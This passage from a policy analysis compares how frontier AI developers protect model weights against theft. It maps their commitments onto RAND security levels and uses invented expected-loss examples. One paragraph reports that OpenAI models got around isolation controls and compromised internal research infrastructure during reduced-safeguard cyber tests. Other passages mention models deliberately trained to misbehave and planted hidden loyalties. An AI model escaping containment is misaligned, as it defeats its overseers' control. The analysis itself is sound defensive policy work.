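| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | The High standard | SL2, or SL3 on a generous reading |
| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person, for example with a science education | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3, or SL2 on a strict reading |
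| Amazon | A non-expert, who must be able to make and use the weapon reliably | Measures against unauthorised access | Unclear |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | G42's level 2 | SL4 or higher if taken literally |

Four of the six fall at SL2, SL3 or somewhere between, which suggests that developers roughly agree about this danger. G42 looks like an outlier, but probably only because of how it worded its level.

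The thresholds also differ. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon, whereas it crosses OpenAI's if it gives meaningful help in creating one. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold months before it crossed Amazon's. Microsoft classifies a model as high-risk if it gives useful help to someone with a science degree, and as critical-risk, which requires stronger security, if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Microsoft might therefore protect a model more strongly than OpenAI would, even if their requirements for high-risk models were identical.

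Comparing developers' security levels also requires some agreement about how dangerous a model is. Two companies can both require SL3 for models that reach a biological weapons threshold and still protect the same model differently, if only one of them judges that the model has reached it.

### What published comparisons measure

METR's comparison records which of nine elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, so NVIDIA's single sentence about weights counts the same as Google's table of levels. The comparison is more useful for the passages it reprints, which let readers compare the promises themselves. Some of these passages are now out of date because METR quotes the frameworks as they were before Google introduced 2+ and before Anthropic recommended SL4.

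*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with a reason and suggestions. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

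Security is part of the category for treating risks, where the median score was 21%. The criteria also call for paired, measurable thresholds, so that a model that reaches a certain level of risk must have protections of a certain strength. A RAND level could serve as the threshold for protections. The company would then have to show that this level keeps the remaining risk below a limit it set in advance. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting such limits, so they have little basis for showing that SL2 is enough or that SL4 is necessary.

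These scores measure whether a company's framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or how well the company protects its weights. A company with excellent security would score badly if its policy were short. The researchers also warn that documents may not reflect practice, so a company could score well with a detailed policy it didn't follow.

The evaluation found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Developers can qualify their references to RAND levels in similar ways. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with" SL4, and Google says its levels are in line with RAND's goals and principles. A lenient reader might call a developer's security roughly SL4 if it could stop most state operations except those that recruit an insider. RAND would not, because attackers can choose the weakest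 route. The wording matters more now that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The evaluation says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company could more easily defend "roughly in line with SL4" than "SL4".

### Recommended, promised and achieved

A developer described as "at SL4" may have recommended SL4, promised it or reached it. Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for models that fully automate AI research. Anthropic's own commitment is weaker than its recommendation, and Google can accept a different level if it judges the security adequate. Neither recommendation shows how strong the company's security is today.

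Other companies make claims about their current security without giving a RAND level. xAI's framework says the company "has implemented" protection sufficient to stop motivated non-state thieves. Anthropic says it has ASL-3 protection. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside auditors check whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such audits can show that a company reliably follows its procedures, but not that ten professionals with $1 million would fail to steal its weights.

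The available estimates of developers' RAND levels come from outsiders. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, while others were much further behind. She stressed that this information wasn't public. Thiergart co-led the SL5 Task Force and worked with people from across the industry, so she was better informed than most outsiders. However, she didn't name the companies or explain how she had judged them.

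The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies as a group "broadly equivalent" to SL3. This fits Thiergart's estimate if the companies made some progress in the following year, but the essay gives no method either. It does cite Anthropic as reporting in February that it allowed only approved programs to run, which the essay counts as an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but through its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware limits.

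Other evidence supports lower estimates. Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out at SL2. The essay describes "cybersecurity blunders" at Anthropic in spring 2026, including a badly configured content system that revealed the existence of Claude Mythos early and the accidental exposure of the source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The essay treats these incidents as signs of a low baseline, despite the SL3 estimate. They don't directly contradict that estimate, because a company can protect its weights well even if its other systems are poorly secured. But they are a reason to doubt that Anthropic applies every control as carefully as SL3 requires.

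OpenAI has provided similar evidence about itself. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that OpenAI models got around isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure during cyber tests with reduced safeguards. SL3 should stop insiders, so if AI agents count as insiders, the affected systems probably fell short of SL3. However, compromising research systems is easier than copying the weights, which may have had stronger protection.

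### One company, several levels

A RAND level describes a system that holds weights, and a company may have many such systems. The essay lists several kinds of model that developers keep for internal use, including "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual trained refusals, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. A company may never test some of these against its capability thresholds, because it doesn't plan to release them.

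Suppose a developer protects its public model at SL3 but keeps a version without refusals on a research server at SL2. Both contain much the same dangerous knowledge, but a thief would prefer the research version because it is easier to steal and needs no training to remove refusals. Reporting the developer as "at SL3" would therefore be misleading. The essay proposes that internal models that pose more risk than the best public one should have stronger default security, sufficient against at least OC4 attackers.

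An estimate for a whole company should therefore refer to the least protected copy of its most dangerous model. Neither Thiergart nor the essay says whether their estimates do.

### What the shared levels make comparable

RAND's levels work well for comparing recommendations, such as Google's and Anthropic's for automated AI research. They also make it easier to notice when a company changes its recommendation, as Google did when it moved from SL2 to 2+. When companies describe attackers in their own words, comparing those descriptions with RAND's attacker classes at least shows which details are missing. Microsoft, for example, could remove most of the doubt about its position by saying how many people and how much money its "cybercrime groups" have.

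Two companies that both reported achieving SL3 might not have comparable security. One could mean that it met RAND's goal for that level and the other that it met RAND's benchmark, and they could also be describing different copies of their weights. Each would also need to say who had checked its claim and when.

Companies have reasons not to publish their security levels. A developer that admitted to being at SL2 would be telling crime syndicates that they had a good chance of stealing its weights. It could instead report its level to a regulator, which could then publish industry-wide results without naming the weakest companies.

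Thiergart suggested, as another incentive, that governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a given security level. That would give companies a reason to have their security assessed, but also a reason to overstate it, so governments would need their own testers before they could grant these benefits.

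## What should set the required level: the model's hazard or the attacker's interest

Developers and standard writers who use RAND's scale disagree about how much security models that can do AI research need. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that fully automates it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is to protect a developer approaching fully automated AI research.

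The documents disagree partly because they describe different capabilities. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the required security level should depend on how much harm a stolen model could do or how hard someone would try to steal it.

### Three descriptions of automated research

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | SL5 Task Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up research | SL3 if the model "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster | Roughly SL4 if progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | No separate threshold |
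| Replacing researchers | SL4 if the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Roughly SL4 if models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers | SL5 for a developer "approaching" full automation |
| Cost limit for replacement | About the same total cost as the team | Up to five times the cost | None |
| Is a forecast enough? | No | Yes, for the doubling | Probably, since the developer only has to be approaching it |

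Suppose a model could replace every researcher at a company, but at four times the cost. It would cross Anthropic's threshold, so Anthropic would advise roughly SL4. It would be too expensive to meet Google's automation threshold, so Google would recommend SL3 at most. If its cost fell to that of the human team, both would recommend SL4. This part of the disagreement is about timing and might last only a few months.

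Forecasts make a bigger difference. Anthropic based its November 2026 decision on expected progress, but under Google's wording, a company in the same position wouldn't reach even the SL3 threshold until a model had actually sped up progress substantially.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but could conclude only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

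Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. For a model that has doubled the pace of AI progress but can't replace the research staff, Google recommends SL3 and Anthropic roughly SL4. The SL5 Task Force lets each developer choose its own threshold, so a cautious developer might want SL5 for the same model.

### Harm, interest and expected loss

One way to choose a level is to ask what a thief could do with the model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen model able to do AI research could improve itself or other systems. The thief could therefore gain abilities the original model lacked. Google gives a similar reason for recommending SL4.

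The other way to set the required level is to ask who would try to steal the model. *Lock down the labs*, from Situational Awareness, argues that the secrets behind human-level AI will deserve the same protection as the designs of the B-21 bomber, because China or others would otherwise take them. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on information security, uses the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, as an example of what a motivated state will steal.

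An attacker's interest depends partly on how much money a theft would save, which Nevo put at hundreds of millions of dollars or more when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. If the weights were worth $200 million to a state, a 10% chance of getting them would be worth $20 million, twice the largest OC4 budget. A defence that stops nine out of ten attempts might therefore not deter the attacker.

A model can be attractive to attackers but pose little hazard, or the reverse. A model that writes unusually persuasive advertisements might be very valuable to competitors while posing little danger to the public. A model that helps novices make a known biological weapon might be very dangerous but of little use to a state that already employs weapons scientists.

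Both belong in an estimate of the loss a developer should expect each year:

**Expected loss = the sum, over all attacker classes, of attempts × chance of success × harm if that class holds the model**

Attackers' interest mainly affects the number of theft attempts, the security level affects the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the model's hazard affects the harm that follows if it does. If nobody wants a model, or nobody could do any harm with it, the expected loss is zero.

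The following numbers are invented, and the harm is in arbitrary units.

| | OC2 attackers | OC4 attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of success at SL2 | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of success at SL4 | 1% | 10% |
| Harm with a weapons-capable model | 100 | 5 |
| Harm with a research-automating model | 1 | 100 |

A weapons-capable model is most dangerous in the hands of amateurs and small groups, who couldn't make the weapon without it, but states pose the greatest danger with a model that automates research because they have the computing power to use it.

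At SL2, the expected yearly loss from the weapons-capable model is (2 × 0.05 × 100) + (1 × 0.8 × 5) = 14. At SL4, it is (2 × 0.01 × 100) + (1 × 0.1 × 5) = 2.5, which is 11.5 lower. For the research-automating model, the same change lowers the loss by about 70, from about 80 to about 10.

Each model could cause up to 100 units of harm if stolen. Moving to SL4 is still about six times as valuable for the research model, because the attackers who could do the most harm with it are also the most able to steal it. A rule based only on worst-case harm would assign both models the same level.

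Google says it stops at SL3 for models that speed up research because the weights alone matter less, and the formula also supports this reasoning. If the weights provided 30% of the harm, moving from SL2 to SL4 would save about 21 instead of 70. Anthropic doesn't make this adjustment.

The example assumes that a state tries equally hard to steal either model, which is unlikely. Suppose it makes three attempts a year on the research model. Multiplying the loss by three would count the same stolen model more than once, so the calculation should use the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 99% at SL2 and 27% at SL4. Moving from SL2 to SL4 then reduces the loss by about 72, much as before, but the remaining loss is 27 instead of 10. More interest from attackers therefore strengthens the case for going beyond SL4, even though the model is no more dangerous.

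### When the thief and the user are different people

Google recommends only level 2+ for the weapons threshold because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. That is why moving to SL4 saves only 11.5 units in the example. But small groups still account for 10 of the 14 units lost at SL2, even though each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, so a low chance of theft isn't sufficient if the harm is large enough.

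Anthropic's advice to the industry also matches the recommended security to the people who would use the model. The recommendation rises to roughly SL4 only for novel weapons, where the likely user is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates rather than an individual or small team.

The weakness of this approach is that one group can steal a model and another can use it. A criminal gang might sell the model it stole. If a state stole the model, one of its employees might leak it. The state might also store its copy carelessly, and a second thief would then only have to get past the state's defences, not the developer's.

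Suppose a state would do 5 units of harm with the weapons-capable model, and a leak would add 100 by giving small groups access to it. With a 10% chance of a leak, the harm from an OC4 theft is 15, and moving from SL2 to SL4 saves 18.5. With a 45% chance, the harm is 50 and the move saves 43, almost four times the original figure.

A 45% chance of a leak may be an overestimate, since a state would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself. But nobody has enough evidence to rule it out, and one leak would be enough because nobody can recall published weights. Google DeepMind mentions leaks as a reason to protect a weapons-capable model, but when it explains why it doesn't set a higher security level, it considers only whether the people who would benefit most could steal the model themselves.

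For cyberattacks, Google relies instead on automated defence and social adaptation after a theft. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders act. If a state could do 10 units of harm a month with a stolen model until defenders caught up, it would do 20 units if they took two months and 80 if they took eight. Moving from SL2 to SL4 would prevent 14 units of harm in the first case and 56 in the second.

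Defenders also can't respond to a theft they don't know about, and a state that used a stolen model for quiet espionage against a few targets at a time might give them no reason to suspect one. Defenders could still use their own models to fix flaws in advance, which would help against every attacker. Fixing flaws in advance supports Google's position better than responding after the theft does.

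### How the United States protects attractive pathogens

US rules for pathogens deal with hazard and attackers' interest separately. Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents, while another set of federal rules covers "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government and keep inventories, and the FBI checks everyone who has access.

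The strictest security rules apply to a subset of agents called Tier 1, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy. Laboratories have to assess and keep monitoring each person's suitability to work with these agents, and put several physical barriers between the agents and the public.

| Agent | Usual biosafety level | Security category |
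| --- | --- | --- |
| Botulinum toxin | 2 | Tier 1 select agent |
| Tuberculosis bacteria, grown in culture | 3 | Not a select agent |
| Lassa virus | 4 | Select agent, but not Tier 1 |

Lassa virus requires the strictest biological containment, but botulinum toxin is subject to stricter rules against theft, so a laboratory couldn't infer either requirement from the other.

The Tier 1 criteria combine the likelihood of misuse with the harm it would cause, much as the formula does. The government makes the list, and it has intelligence about potential attackers that laboratories lack. AI developers are in a similar position to the laboratories, because they can test what a model can do but know much less about which states are planning to steal it.

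A similar division of labour could work for AI. Developers or regulators could set a minimum security level according to a model's capabilities, and the government could raise it if intelligence showed that a state was targeting the weights. A developer at SL3 might then have to move to SL4, even though its model hadn't changed.

The main difficulty would be timing. Anthrax has attracted weapons programmes for decades, but a frontier model may lose most of its appeal to attackers within a year as competitors catch up. A developer also can't build SL4 defences in the weeks after a warning, so the government would have to warn developers early or pay them to prepare for attacks that might never come.

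### The weakest copy

A developer can protect only its own weights, and a thief may be able to get a similar model from someone else. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. He thinks perfect protection against theft at three of them would bring almost no safety benefit, because a state would steal from one of the other seven.

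In the same interview, he says he has never understood why a partial victory in AI safety would be worth nothing, and he expects safeguards at the leading companies to help even if other companies do less. Theft is different because the attacker chooses which company to target.

A smaller example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose two developers have equivalent research-automating models at SL2, and a state makes one attempt on each. Using the earlier chances of success, and assuming that the attempts are independent:

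| Security | Chance that the state gets a model | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both at SL2 | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% | 96 |
| One at SL4, one at SL2 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 82% | 82 |
| Both at SL4 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% | 19 |

The first developer to improve saves 14 units and the second saves 63, so if both spend the same amount, the first gets a much worse return. This supports Google's view that its recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them.

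But the first developer's contribution still has value, because the second can't achieve the saving of 63 until the first has acted. A developer that shows SL4 is workable might also help to make it compulsory. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published when Anthropic released its new policy, Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require practices that companies already use.

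Models are also rarely equivalent. If the leading developer is three months ahead, a thief who settles for a competitor's model gets one that is three months behind. That gap matters more if AI is speeding up research. At double the usual pace, three months would bring six months of ordinary progress.

Even if every company improved its security, the number of targets would still matter. If ten companies were at SL4 and a state had a 10% chance of stealing a model from each, trying all ten would give it about a 65% chance of getting at least one. Keeping the most dangerous models at fewer companies could reduce the risk as much as raising the security level, though it would also concentrate power.

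The argument is much stronger if anyone can download a similar model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to theft. A competitor's badly guarded model is different, because attackers may not have stolen it yet. In the two-developer example, the first developer's improvement has value only because the competitor at SL2 still has a 20% chance of keeping its model secure.

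Google's wording blurs this difference. Google may lower its recommended level if a model isn't meaningfully more capable than "publicly available models that have weaker security". Those could include models that the public can use only through a company's website, with filters and account checks that someone who stole Google's weights wouldn't face.

### Choosing what to compare with

The weakest-copy argument is based on marginal risk, which is the extra risk a model adds over some baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

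Google DeepMind uses two baselines in its framework. It decides whether a model crosses a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. It can then lower the recommended security after comparing the model with publicly available ones. A model could therefore count as severely dangerous and still need only ordinary security.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this approach with a rule in European transport, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. The rule makes sense for railways because the baseline is stable and has a safety record, but an AI developer may be comparing itself with a competitor whose security nobody has checked.

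Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the total risk by 5%, each could honestly report that it had made little difference, but the total would end up 63% higher.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but draws attention to clauses that let companies lower their safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Williams and Freund point out that a developer relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small, even when it isn't.

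Anthropic has a partial remedy. If it thinks the industry poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk itself, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Google could adopt a similar rule for its own exceptions, requiring a published comparison and approval from outside the team that wants to release the model before allowing a lower security level.

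### What higher security costs

The formula covers only the benefits of security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how much a developer might have to give up to achieve it. In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach capabilities calling for protection against states within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to achieve that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings.

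Karnofsky also rejects the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He works for Anthropic, which would bear these costs, but RAND also thought companies would need government help to reach SL5.

A developer has to compare the cost of an upgrade with the saving. If moving from SL2 to SL4 cost the equivalent of 30 units a year, it would be worthwhile for the research-automating model, where it saves about 70, but not for the weapons-capable model, where it saves 11.5. It would also be worthwhile for the weapons-capable model if the chance of a leak were 45%. But if a competitor had an equivalent research model at SL2, a developer that upgraded its own research model alone would save only 14 units, less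 than the cost.

The effort that goes into protecting weights might also achieve more in other security work. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's focus on weights increased its capacity for security work, but he worries it led the company to neglect many small improvements that would protect against a wider range of threats. He has become more interested in integrity, which means preventing attackers from sabotaging a model or planting a hidden loyalty in it.

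The weakest-copy problem doesn't apply to integrity. If attackers sabotaged seven of ten companies' models, customers could still switch to the three reliable ones. A developer that expects its competitors to have poor security therefore benefits more from protecting its model against tampering than against theft. Theft is still dangerous, because a reliable model can help a thief build a weapon.

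Any requirement to protect weights also prevents a developer from publishing them, so outside researchers lose the chance to study and adapt the model. In the example, publishing the weapons-capable model would give it to both classes of attacker and cause 105 units of harm, compared with an expected 14 at SL2. The benefits of publication would have to be worth at least 91 units to justify it. If people could already download an equally capable model, the extra harm would be close to zero and even modest benefits would be enough.

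Better security might even encourage states to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that if rivals can soon steal the most advanced AI, a country gains less by building it first and has less to fear from falling behind. Securing the weights makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so states have more reason to hurry. The post presents this effect as plausible but doesn't claim it is likely.

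A secure lead could also reduce racing. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a country with a large lead might find it easier to negotiate an agreement to slow down. When the race is close, a country could win by breaking such an agreement. Theft tends to turn a large lead into a close race, so better security could help keep a deal possible. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leading country wants to negotiate.

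These costs help explain why people still disagree about whether to require SL4 or SL5. Suppose a state launches a top-priority OC5 operation against a research-automating model once every two years, with a 70% chance of success at SL4 and 20% at SL5. Moving to SL5 would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) × 100 = 25 units a year. Someone who thinks the SL5 Task Force can bring the cost down to 10 units a year should choose SL5. Someone who thinks SL5 would require a pause of several years should choose SL4, even if the two agree about how dangerous the model is and how much states want it.
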